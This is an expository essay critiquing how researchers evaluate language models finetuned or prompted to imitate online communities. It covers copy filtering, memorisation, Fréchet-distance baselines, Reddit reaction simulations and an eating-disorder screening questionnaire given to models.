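To test whether finetuning teaches a model to write like a particular community or only like Twitter users in general, a researcher could finetune one copy of the model on the community's tweets and another on the same number of random tweets, then give both the same topics and the same examples in the prompt. If the first copy's output is no closer to the community's tweets than the second's, finetuning has taught it only to write tweets. In the Twitter study, the finetuned models' higher score in classifier transfer suggests that they learned more than that, since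 a general Twitter style would not help a classifier tell six Twitter communities apart.

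## How much do the scores depend on filtering, copied text and the choice of reference?

Before calculating scores, researchers decide which generated posts to delete and which human posts to compare the rest with. These decisions can change the results as much as the choice between finetuning and prompting. For example, Chu and colleagues published two versions of their six-community Twitter study, with different filters and quite different scores.

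### Two versions of the Twitter study

In the August 2024 version, the community-origin classifier scored 0.75 on tweets from the finetuned model and 0.59 on tweets from the prompted one, and the finetuned model had a lower Fréchet distance than the baseline in all six communities. In the final version, the classifier's scores fell to 0.53 and 0.40, and the Fréchet result reversed for the weight loss drugs community, where the finetuned model's distance rose from 0.40 to 1.99 and the baseline's fell from 1.04 to 0.90.

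For the final version, the researchers generated more tweets per topic and deleted duplicates, incoherent tweets and near-copies of the human tweets. Copying could have inflated the earlier scores. The finetuned models and the classifier were trained on the same human corpus, so the classifier's training data may have included the original of a copied tweet. If 40% of a model's tweets were copies, and the classifier recognised 95% of the copies but only 50% of the rest, its accuracy would be 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.68. Deleting the copies would lower it to 0.50 without any change to the model.

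However, several things changed at once, including the reported metric, so we can't tell from the two versions how much of the fall was due to copying. The final version calls its scores "F1 accuracy", and it is unclear whether they are comparable with the earlier ones. The baseline's score also fell by about as much as the finetuned models' (32% and 29%), although the baseline never trained on the tweets. The Fréchet distances for weight loss drugs fit the copying explanation better, because most of the change was in the finetuned tweets.

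The researchers could separate the causes by scoring the same generated tweets before and after each deletion step, using one classifier and one metric throughout.

### How ROUGE-L finds near-copies

Chu and colleagues deleted a generated tweet if its ROUGE-L similarity to any human tweet from the community was above 0.7. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced this measure to compare automatic summaries with human ones. It is based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have *m* and *n* words,

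ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (*m* + *n*)

This is the F1 formula again, with LCS/*m* as precision and LCS/*n* as recall.

For example, the Twitter study includes a 20-word human tweet from the body-image community and a 23-word tweet by the prompted baseline for the same community. Their first 15 words are identical, beginning "everyone has something about their body". The human tweet ends "Love the body you have!" and the generated one ends "love yourself, love your body, love your life". The endings share "love" and "body" in that order, so the LCS is 17 words and ROUGE-L is 34/43 = 0.79.

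The baseline therefore produced a near-copy without any finetuning, presumably because the original was in its prompt. Chu and colleagues state the 0.7 rule for the finetuned tweets. If they did not also apply it to the prompted tweets, the baseline's copies remained in the final comparison and gave it an unfair advantage.

The threshold of 0.7 is a convention from a different task, keeping newly generated instructions from repeating old ones. *SeRL* (2025) uses it for this purpose, following earlier work. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.7 removed about half of its generated instructions, while 0.85 removed about 20%. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) tests whether a model can complete its training texts, and counts only scores below 0.2 as low memorisation. In the Twitter study, a generated tweet that scores 0.65 against a real one would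 pass the filter, even though the two share about two thirds of their words. Reporting the results for several thresholds would be safer.

### Deleting too much

A ROUGE-L filter can also delete posts that the model didn't copy. "I want to be thin" and "I want to be skinny" have a ROUGE-L score of 0.8, and with up to 10,000 human tweets to match, a short generated tweet can easily resemble one by chance. People also repeat familiar sayings, so a model that posts one is behaving like a member of the community. For example, one of the human tweets in the healthy-lifestyle community is the saying that we grow old because we stop exercising.

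The filter therefore needs a human baseline. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) provides one for a related measure, the share of a text made up of strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word on the internet. The human texts were all posted after the models' training data ended. The average share for the main models tested was between 7% and 15%. The median human text had no such strings, whether it was a story, an explanation or a film review. But the average for human film reviews was over 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarised.

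A researcher could run the ROUGE-L filter on human posts that were not in the model's training data. If it flags 5% of them, a similar rate among generated posts is not evidence of memorisation. Deleting the flagged posts from only the generated corpus would make that corpus more original than the group's own writing.

Removing duplicates can hide a lack of variety. If a model writes the same tweet 700 times in 1,000 attempts, deleting the repeats leaves at most 301 different tweets, which may look as varied as the human ones. Researchers should therefore report the share of each model's tweets that each rule deletes.

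### Selecting predictable posts

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)]

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 10 equally likely tokens. A four-token post with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/50 and 1/50 has a perplexity of 10, and so does one in which every token has a probability of 1/10.

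Chu and colleagues used BERTweet's perplexity as a measure of quality. They treated generated tweets that scored above 400 as incoherent and deleted them. They had also chosen the human tweets by perplexity, keeping the 10,000 with the lowest scores in each community.

But predictable text isn't necessarily good or typical. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, wrote a program that repeats the 64 most common tokens of a text collection in a fixed order. Its output had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text from the same collection. They explain this by splitting the logarithm of the perplexity into two parts:

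log perplexity = [*H*(*G*) + KL(*G*‖*R*)] / length

Here *G* is the distribution of the texts, *R* is the distribution of the model that scores them, and *H*(*G*) is the entropy of *G*, a measure of variety. Perplexity can fall because the texts fit the scoring model better or because they are less varied. Choosing the human tweets with the lowest perplexity probably removes some of the jokes, misspellings and odd remarks that make a community's writing varied. The researchers then finetune a model on this filtered sample and compare its output with the same sample.

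The selection was also much stricter for some communities than for others. The researchers kept about 1% of the roughly 1.03 million tweets in the pro-eating-disorder community's clusters, although many of the rest were presumably retweets or comments, which they removed first. The anti-eating-disorder and body-image communities had fewer than 10,000 original tweets each, so the researchers kept them all. This uneven selection may partly explain differences in scores between communities.

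Members of the weight loss drug community mostly discuss Ozempic, yet by the study's count, none of the community's 10,000 human tweets contains the word "Ozempic" or "Wegovy". This weakens one earlier explanation for the reversed Fréchet distance, that the human tweets are mostly about Ozempic. Cleaning had removed the hashtags, and the perplexity rule may also have removed tweets that name the drugs. BERTweet dates from 2020, so it may assign high perplexity to drug names that became common later. The study's example of a human tweet from this community is an advertisement for keto diet pills.

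BERTweet both selected the human tweets and produced the embeddings for the Fréchet distance used to score the generated ones. To measure the effect of the selection, a researcher could calculate the distance between the selected tweets and a random sample of the same community's tweets. If that distance is close to the one between the selected tweets and the finetuned model's tweets, the choice of human tweets affects the score about as much as the finetuned model's faults do.

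### How much finetuned models memorise

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, finetuned models on a million text sequences in each run, with one pass through the data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model's most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. They left out sequences that the model could complete before finetuning. For Pythia 1.4B, the share of sequences memorised ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for company emails, and was 4.1% for conversations with ChatGPT.

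The rates for tweets could be quite different. Most tweets are too short for this test, and Chu and colleagues made three passes through their data. In addition, the rate measures how many training texts a model can complete from their beginnings, not how much of its ordinary output is copied.

The texts that the models memorised had lower perplexity than other texts on average, and they usually contained more phrases that occur elsewhere in the training data. This is the most relevant finding for the Twitter study, because selecting human tweets for low perplexity may favour the tweets that a model memorises most easily. Larger models also memorised more. At the growth rates Borkar and colleagues measured, a model ten times as large would memorise about 2.5 to 7 times as many sequences.

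The training method also affects how much a model reuses its training text. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, compared full finetuning, which adjusts every parameter, with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They trained for ten passes through a collection of scientific papers. When each training text appeared 20 times, a plagiarism detector flagged more than half of the fully finetuned GPT-2 Small's output as paraphrased from the training data, but almost none of the LoRA model's.

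Wang and Li also calculated the cosine similarity between each generated text and the closest training text, and treated values above 0.8 as a strong resemblance. Unlike ROUGE-L, cosine similarity can detect a paraphrase that shares few words with its source. But in a community where everyone writes about the same diet, many posts that weren't copied may also score high, so this check also needs a human baseline.

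A model can reveal a training text's content without reproducing its wording. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) added 100 invented patients, each with a made-up medicine, to a set of synthetic medical records and repeated some of these patients' records up to 64 times. The finetuned models generally assigned a higher probability to a medicine's name the more often its record appeared, whether the prompt was the beginning of the record or a question about the patient. Chu and colleagues note that some of their tweets disclose diagnoses and body weights. A generated tweet could repeat one person's story in new words and still pass a ROUGE-L filter.

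A model may also copy text from its original training data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers finetuned models only on works by the novelist Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by other authors. Counting only runs of five or more words, the models reproduced at least 2.5 times as much of each book as GPT-4o did without this finetuning. Finetuning on recent tweets might likewise make a model repeat older tweets from its original training, and comparing its output only with the finetuning tweets would miss this.

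### Comparing a model with its own training posts

The Twitter study compares the models' tweets with the same human tweets that Chu and colleagues used to finetune the models. Without a copy filter, a model that reproduced its training tweets exactly would have a Fréchet distance of 0, which is lower than even new tweets by real members would get. The filter removes the most obvious copies, but a model can still lower its distance by reproducing accidental features of the training sample.

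Holding out some human posts for the comparison is a clear improvement, but it doesn't penalise copying. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) shows this for images by treating the training images as if a generator had produced them and comparing them with a real generator's output.

| Measure (lower is better) | Real generator | Copies of the training images |
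|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance from the training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| Fréchet distance from unseen images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Neural network measure, unseen images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The copies still score best by a wide margin on unseen images, because the training images are a real sample of what the generator should produce. For posts, the distance between copied training posts and reserved posts is the human-human floor, so a model that copies its training posts gets a perfect score.

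The measure in the last row, based on how well a neural network learns to separate the two sets of images, ranks the real generator slightly ahead. The network is given so many samples that it can learn to recognise the copies when they recur. Detecting copies this way for a community with 10,000 training posts would require generating far more than 10,000 posts and keeping the duplicates, which the usual cleaning removes. Most researchers will find it easier to check for copies separately.

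### New topics and changing language

The 27 assigned topics are rare in the human tweets, so some of the measured distance may come from subject matter alone. Chu and colleagues note that the models' tweets on new topics may not match what members would say.

Chu and colleagues warn that a community's language, topics and sentiments shift, so a model trained on old tweets may not match current discussions. Their search terms include both "meanspo" (insults meant to motivate weight loss) and the coded respelling "m34nspo". Training tweets that end in March 2023 don't include codes that members invented later.

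The tweets in the study cover about six months. If a researcher trains a model on the first five months and compares its output with the sixth, some of the distance will come from changes in the human posts over time rather than from faults in the imitation. The researcher can measure that part by comparing human posts from the two periods.

### A sounder procedure

A more reliable comparison would avoid most of these problems and cost little more than the usual one:

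1. **Reserve human posts before training.** Set aside all posts by some of the authors, including posts from after the training period. If one prolific member's posts are in both sets, the finetuned model gets credit for learning that person's habits, and the floor is too low.
2. **Clean every corpus in the same way.** Take a random sample of human posts instead of the most predictable ones. Report how many posts each rule deletes from each corpus.
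3. **Match topics and lengths.** Summarise the subject of each reserved post in a few words and ask every model for a post about it. Compare the full texts first, since length is part of a group's style, then repeat the comparison with human and generated posts of similar length.
4. **Compute the human-human floor.** Divide the reserved authors into two groups and measure the distance between their posts. Mehri and colleagues likewise based their floor on different users with similar goals. Use the same number of posts as in the other comparisons, because the Fréchet distance depends on sample size. Calculate a second floor between earlier and later posts to measure change over time.
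5. **Include several comparisons.** Measure the distance from the reserved posts to the output of a vanilla model, a prompted baseline and the finetuned model, and to human posts from another community.
6. **Check for copying.** Find the closest training post to each generated post, and do the same for the reserved human posts. The generated posts should not be much closer to the training posts than the reserved posts are.
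7. **Repeat everything.** Draw new samples of authors, generate new posts and finetune the model several times with different random seeds. Report an interval for each score, and resample whole authors instead of single posts, because posts by one person tend to be alike.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher follows this procedure for a keto forum and gets the following Fréchet distances. All the numbers are invented.

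| Text compared with the reserved keto posts | Distance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by other keto members (floor) | 0.05 | 100% |
| Human posts from a running forum | 0.30 | 75% |
| Finetuned model | 0.55 | 50% |
| Prompted baseline | 0.75 | 30% |
| Vanilla model | 1.05 | 0% |

The gap is the difference between the vanilla model and the floor, so the finetuned model has closed

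(1.05 − 0.55) / (1.05 − 0.05) = 50%

of it, compared with 30% for the prompted baseline. If the finetuned model's distance ranges from 0.49 to 0.61 over repeated runs, the share ranges from 44% to 56%.

Posts from the running forum are closer to the keto posts than the finetuned model's are, even though the runners aren't trying to sound like keto dieters. The model may have learned mainly how people write on forums. To find out, the researcher would also measure the model's distance from the running forum. If that distance is only 0.40, the model writes more like the runners than like the group it is supposed to imitate.

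A model that copied its training posts would have a distance of about 0.05 and appear to close the whole gap. Only the copying check would detect this, because every post would exactly match one in the training data.

The 50% figure also depends on the scale. The Fréchet distance adds up squared differences, and some researchers might prefer its square root. Taking the square root changes the three distances to 0.22, 1.02 and 0.74, and the finetuned model then closes only 35% of the gap. The ranking of the models stays the same, so the ranking and the intervals are safer to rely on than the exact percentage.

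## If the text matches overall, can the model stand in for the group?

Researchers rarely finetune a model on a community's posts just to get more posts. They usually want to learn something about the members, such as how they would react to a new rule or whether they are at risk of an eating disorder. A close match between two corpora supports such uses less than it seems to, because it is direct evidence for only the weakest of these claims:

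| Claim | Evidence it needs | A use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Taken together, the generated posts resemble members' posts | A comparison of the two corpora, with a human-human floor | Testing a moderation filter on realistic posts |
| The model reacts to a particular event as members would | A comparison event by event, on events outside the training data | Predicting the response to a new forum rule |
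| The model's answers reveal what members believe | Members' own answers to the same questions | Screening a community for health risks |

### Why a matching corpus is not enough

Suppose members of a forum about weight-loss drugs write the same number of comments on two news stories, a price cut and a shortage. Nine in ten comments on the price cut are happy, and nine in ten comments on the shortage are angry. A model that ignores the news and writes happy and angry comments at random, in equal numbers, exactly matches the forum's overall emotion distribution. But its comment on a story has the same mood as a randomly chosen member's comment on that story only 50% of the time. Another member's comment would match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

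Two forums could have identical posts even if members of one mean what they write and members of the other are mostly joking or keeping up appearances. The two groups would answer a confidential survey quite differently, but training on either forum would produce the same model, so its answers can't be right about both. Even perfect prediction of every post would therefore not establish what members believe.

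### How Reddit communities reacted to COVID news

*Handle with CARE* compares aggregate and event-level accuracy on the same data. The researchers collected Reddit posts from 2020 that linked to news articles about COVID-19. Their test set has 2,166 articles and 9,947 reactions from 207 communities. The reactions are the most upvoted comments directly under each post, up to five.

Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote one comment per post with each of three prompts. The shortest prompt contained only the headline and the first 500 characters of the article. Another added the community's name. The longest also included the community's description of itself and told the model to reason step by step about the community and the news before commenting. The researchers did not finetune either model, so the results apply to prompted baselines.

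GPT-5 labelled the tone of every real and generated comment with one adjective, such as "sarcastic" or "hopeful". Three annotators checked 207 of these labels and accepted about 96%. The researchers then grouped the adjectives into positive, negative, and neutral or mixed attitudes.

Aggregate accuracy was measured by averaging the attitudes in each community's comments and checking whether communities with more negative real comments also had more negative generated ones. Adding the community's name to the prompt greatly improved this correlation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the longest prompt. Both models also got better at reproducing which communities resemble each other in tone.

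These gains largely disappear when each comment is compared with the real reactions to the same post. In the table, a tone match means the adjective describing the comment also describes at least one of the real comments.

| Source of the comment | Attitude matches | Exact tone matches | Sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, article only | 0.63 | 0.36 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with community name | 0.62 | 0.35 | 30.2% |
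| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with description and reasoning | 0.60 | 0.31 | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, article only | 0.59 | 0.31 | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with community name | 0.63 | 0.34 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with description and reasoning | 0.62 | 0.31 | 22.5% |
| Tone chosen at random | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Most upvoted real comment | 0.68 | 1.00 | 23.6% |
| All real comments | – | – | 22.2% |

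The longest prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's sarcasm from 37.3% to 22.2%, exactly the human rate, but its exact tone matches also fell, from 0.36 to 0.31. The model was apparently not sarcastic about the same news as people were. If members are sarcastic about 22 out of 100 articles and a model is sarcastic about 22 chosen at random, only about five articles will be the same.

The fall in tone matches is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a model can score higher by overusing a common tone. If 22% of real comments are sarcastic, and the comments on an article are independent of each other, at least one of five will be sarcastic for 1 − 0.78⁵ = 71% of articles. A program that was always sarcastic would then score 0.71, about twice either model's best score. The true figure is probably lower, since some articles attract more sarcasm than others. But a model that cuts back on sarcasm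 can lose matches without getting worse at judging the news. It is safer to conclude only that Gemini 2.5 Pro got no better at reacting to particular events.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did improve somewhat when the prompt named the community, with the correlation between real and simulated attitudes across posts rising from 0.13 to 0.34. But much of that gain only closed its initial gap with the older model's 0.27. Both models also tended to write negative comments about news that members had not received negatively.

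In the reference rows, the most upvoted real comment matches the community's overall attitude only 68% of the time, presumably because members disagree. The models' 59% to 63% is therefore fairly close to what one comment can achieve. The 1.00 for tone is not a realistic target, because the top comment is one of the comments it is compared with. Comparing one real comment with the others would give a fairer human-human floor. A program that always predicts a negative attitude would also be a useful comparison, since it might score quite well on news about a pandemic.

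Even the event-level scores may be too high. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* warns that a model may reproduce events from its training data instead of simulating them, and Gemini's training data could well include Reddit threads from 2020.

### Gains for some communities and losses for others

An average can also hide large differences between communities. The researchers counted how many communities moved to a higher or lower range of scores for tone, treating synonyms as matches.

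| Change to the prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro: better / worse | Gemini 3.1 Pro: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the name | 79 / 85 | 95 / 75 |
| Then adding description and reasoning | 59 / 93 | 53 / 86 |
| Both changes together | 71 / 103 | 88 / 88 |

Some of this is noise, because the test set has about 11 posts per community and one changed comment can move a community's score by nine percentage points. Chance could explain the difference between the gains and losses from adding the name. But adding the description and reasoning hurt clearly more communities than it helped, for both models. The researchers don't try to explain why those particular communities lost accuracy, because they don't know enough about all 207 communities.

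Small communities seem harder to model. Lin and Wei found that models predicted the preferences of Reddit communities with few subscribers less accurately than those of popular ones. Models were also worse at predicting how opinion divides within a community than at picking its favourite option. A good average result is therefore weak evidence that a model can simulate one small forum, or the minority within it.

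None of this proves that finetuned models would fail in the same way, but the two studies of German political replies described earlier suggest they might. Finetuning improved the overall mix of replies in one study and hardly changed the distance to the real reply in the other.

### Giving the models a health questionnaire

Besides comparing text, Chu and colleagues used their six finetuned models to estimate the risk of eating disorders in each community. They gave the models questions from the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener, a questionnaire designed for individuals. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers kept its most common answer to each.

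The main result is a weight concerns score from 0 to 100. It averages the answers to five questions, which ask how much the person worries about weight and shape, how afraid they are of gaining three pounds, when they last dieted, how important their weight is to them, and whether they ever feel fat. Three yes-or-no criteria also indicate risk.

| Community | Weight concerns score | Weight matters more than most things | At least moderately afraid of gaining three pounds | Several risky ways of controlling weight |
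|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 45.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keto and diet | 33.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight loss drugs | 16.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Body image | 15.0 | No | No | No |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-eating-disorder | 13.3 | No | No | No |

The ranking fits what the communities post. Chu and colleagues see the keto community's high score as a sign that the community may be a gateway to eating disorders.

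The individual answers are less convincing. The pro-eating-disorder model's most common answer was that it worries about its weight and shape a little less than other people. The keto model answered that it had never been on a diet and never felt fat. The ranking of the top two communities depends on that strange answer about dieting. If the keto model had answered that it was on a diet now, its score would have risen by 100/5 = 20 points to 53.3, above the pro-eating-disorder model's.

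The yes-or-no results are also inconsistent. The anti-eating-disorder model answered that it was moderately afraid of gaining three pounds, which should count as a yes under the study's rule. The keto, body-image and healthy-lifestyle models gave identical answers about vomiting, laxatives, excessive exercise and fasting, but the table records a yes only for keto.

Some answers may have little to do with the communities. Five of the six models answered "never" when asked whether they felt fat, and "never" is the first option on the list. Reversing the options would show whether the models favour the first one. Most of the training examples were general instructions rather than tweets, and a multiple-choice question looks more like an instruction than a tweet. The study doesn't include answers from the model without finetuning, so readers can't tell which answers changed because of the tweets.

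Majority voting can also hide the share of members who are ill, which is the figure that matters for screening. Suppose 40% of a community's members are severely ill and the other 60% have no symptoms. Even if a model reproduced these proportions perfectly, the majority vote would give the healthy answer to every question.

### What could validate the answers?

The study collected no answers from members, so nobody knows whether the ranking is right. The ranking agrees with the posts, but that doesn't prove it right, because the models learned from those posts. Anyone who had read them would have put the pro-eating-disorder community first. The questionnaire would be most useful for communities like keto, where the posts don't make the answer clear, and those communities also most need a comparison with members' real answers.

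Such comparisons are possible for other topics. The models in the early study of Republican and Democratic tweets did well when checked against a national survey. Lin and Wei finetuned a model on the preferences of Reddit communities and found that it predicted individuals' answers to social surveys better than a model prompted with each person's details. Community text can therefore contain useful information about the opinions people give in surveys, but it is harder to determine whether it reveals symptoms that people hide.

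Lin and Wei also found a reason for caution. In one of their tasks, models had to identify a community from possible replies and the share of members who preferred each. When the researchers left out the shares, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy, so it seems to have recognised most communities from the topic or wording of the replies.

### The case for screening communities and the risks

Chu and colleagues have reasons beyond the cost of surveys and the effect of stigma on answers for questioning models instead of members. They consider it impractical, and potentially unethical, to give members a screening test individually. They also object to predicting a person's mental illness from their posts without consent. Studying the community as a whole avoids singling anyone out and could help moderators intervene. Doing nothing is harmful too, because anorexia is one of the deadliest mental illnesses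 and taking part in communities that promote it raises the risk.

But the posts come from a small part of the community. The pro-eating-disorder community has about 84,800 users, and its model was trained on 10,000 of their tweets. Even if every tweet had a different author, 88% of the users would have written none of them. People who mostly read may be healthier than those who post, or they may be more ill and more ashamed.

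Chu and colleagues acknowledge that members who differ from the majority are also easy to miss. They add that doctors have long underdiagnosed eating disorders in African American and Hispanic adolescents, and that a model could pick up similar biases from its data.

A label for the whole community can also be wrong about many of its members. If half of the 84,800 users were at risk, treating all of them as ill would mislabel about 42,000 people. Chu and colleagues warn that this could lead to unjust bans, and that people who feel watched may censor themselves or leave a supportive space. They recommend that human moderators review the model's decisions. The accuracy needed depends on the consequences. Banning people requires more accuracy than showing everyone in the community a link to a helpline, which does little harm to those who don't need it.

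### Training on stance and emotion instead of wording

If imitating posts teaches a model mainly how people write, training it on what they are trying to express might help. *HumanLM* tests this idea on individual users. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that scores well. In some training steps, the model describes one aspect of how a user would respond: their belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or style of communication. For example, it might write that the user "strongly agrees with student loan forgiveness". An AI judge scores how well this description fits the user's real reply. In other steps, the model writes a reply and the judge scores it. After training, the model reasons about these aspects before replying to a new post.

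The researchers tested the models on data from about 26,000 users, including comments on news videos, book reviews, political discussions and emails. A second AI judge identified one to three key points in each real reply and calculated

score = max(0, coverage − penalty)

where coverage is how well the generated reply expresses these points, from 0 to 1, and the penalty is for irrelevant or contradictory additions. A reply that covers half of the points (0.5) but adds a fair amount of irrelevant material (0.4) scores only 0.1. The table shows the average scores, multiplied by 100.

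| Version of Qwen3 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Finetuned to imitate replies | 6.5 |
| No further training | 9.5 |
| Rewarded for replies only, with reasoning | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

Finetuning on replies made the model worse. Its replies had the right tone but were too long and often took the opposite side from the real user, which fits the possible trade-off between style and meaning discussed earlier. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of score that the researchers used in the test, while the imitation training did not, so the fairer comparison is between 13.2 and 10.4. That difference suggests that training on stance, emotion and the other aspects helps. All the scores are low, so even the best model usually missed most of what the person had said or added things the person hadn't.

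In a further test, 111 people described themselves, wrote a reply to a Reddit post about a personal conflict, and compared it with replies from three models. HumanLM's reply was judged closest by 41.4% of them, the untrained model with reasoning by 30.6%, and the version rewarded for replies only by 27.9%. Choosing at random would give each model a third. HumanLM's lead is statistically significant, but the test did not include the model finetuned to imitate replies, so it can't show that people prefer HumanLM to that model.

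Participants rated HumanLM's replies 6.5 out of 10 on average for similarity to their own. The study gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share who found them mostly similar or nearly identical. These results are hard to judge without knowing how similar two people's replies to the same post would be. In one post, a man cancels a family holiday because his stepdaughters hid his daughter's passport. Many people would probably take the same side, so a model could agree with a participant without knowing anything about them.

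The stances and emotions in the training data are also inferences from text, made by an AI judge. Nobody asked the commenters what they really thought. *HumanLM* makes valuable progress in predicting what people will say, but what they say publicly can still differ from what they privately believe. The 111 participants did describe their own beliefs, values and emotions. Comparing their descriptions with the model's would be a more direct test, but the study reports only how similar and how humanlike the replies seemed.

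### Should models replace human participants?

Social scientists disagree about how far models can stand in for people. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for simulated participants in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. One of their strongest examples covers 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 scored 91% on an adjusted correlation measure when predicting the average treatment effects, compared with 84% for members of the public. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

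These results are better evidence than a matching corpus because the researchers compared predictions with people's actual answers. The 85% figure also accounts for the fact that people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. But a long interview about someone's life contains much more information than a few public posts. Anthis and colleagues also report that accuracy was substantially lower for particular groups than for whole populations, and that models often reproduce broad patterns while getting individual questionnaire items wrong. They think simulations are ready for pilot and exploratory studies, and that wider use may soon be possible as models improve.

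Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared free-text answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities such as women, Black men and people with impaired vision. They also asked people outside each group to answer as they imagined a member would. The models' answers were often closer to these imitations than to the members' own answers. For example, when prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border.

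Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where text that mentions an identity is often written by someone who does not share it. They explicitly leave open whether the problem affects models trained on text linked to its writers' identity. The models in the Twitter study are close to that case because they were finetuned on a community's own posts, so this objection is weaker for them than for prompted models.

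Their other main objection is that models flatten groups by ignoring differences between members, which they attribute to training that rewards likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model does best on this objective when it reproduces the full distribution, including rare texts. Limited data, later training as an assistant, and sampling methods that favour probable tokens may matter more. Whatever the cause, finetuning on a group's posts does not automatically restore the missing variety.

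Using a model to stand in for a group could do harm even if the model were accurate. Wang and colleagues point out that caretakers and relatives have often spoken for autistic people and asked for medical treatment, while autistic people wanted inclusion and less stigma. Researchers could likewise use a simulated community as an excuse not to ask the real one. Wang and colleagues still accept that models may have a place in pilot studies, or where taking part could expose people to distressing content. The second exception might well apply to research on eating disorders.

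The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, and much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as validation. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* reports that many simulation studies rely only on whether the output seems believable, and that even the most rigorous ones fail to show operational validity. A simulation has operational validity if it is accurate enough for its intended purpose in the situations where people will use it. By this standard, a model can be accurate enough to test a moderation filter but useless for diagnosis.

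*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that simulations are mainly useful for finding social patterns and generating hypotheses, and that researchers should limit their claims accordingly. The keto model's answer that it had never been on a diet could suggest one such hypothesis. The answer may be an error, or it may reflect keto dieters who regard keto as a way of life rather than a diet. If so, the questionnaire would underestimate their risk. A researcher could test this by asking a few dozen keto dieters.
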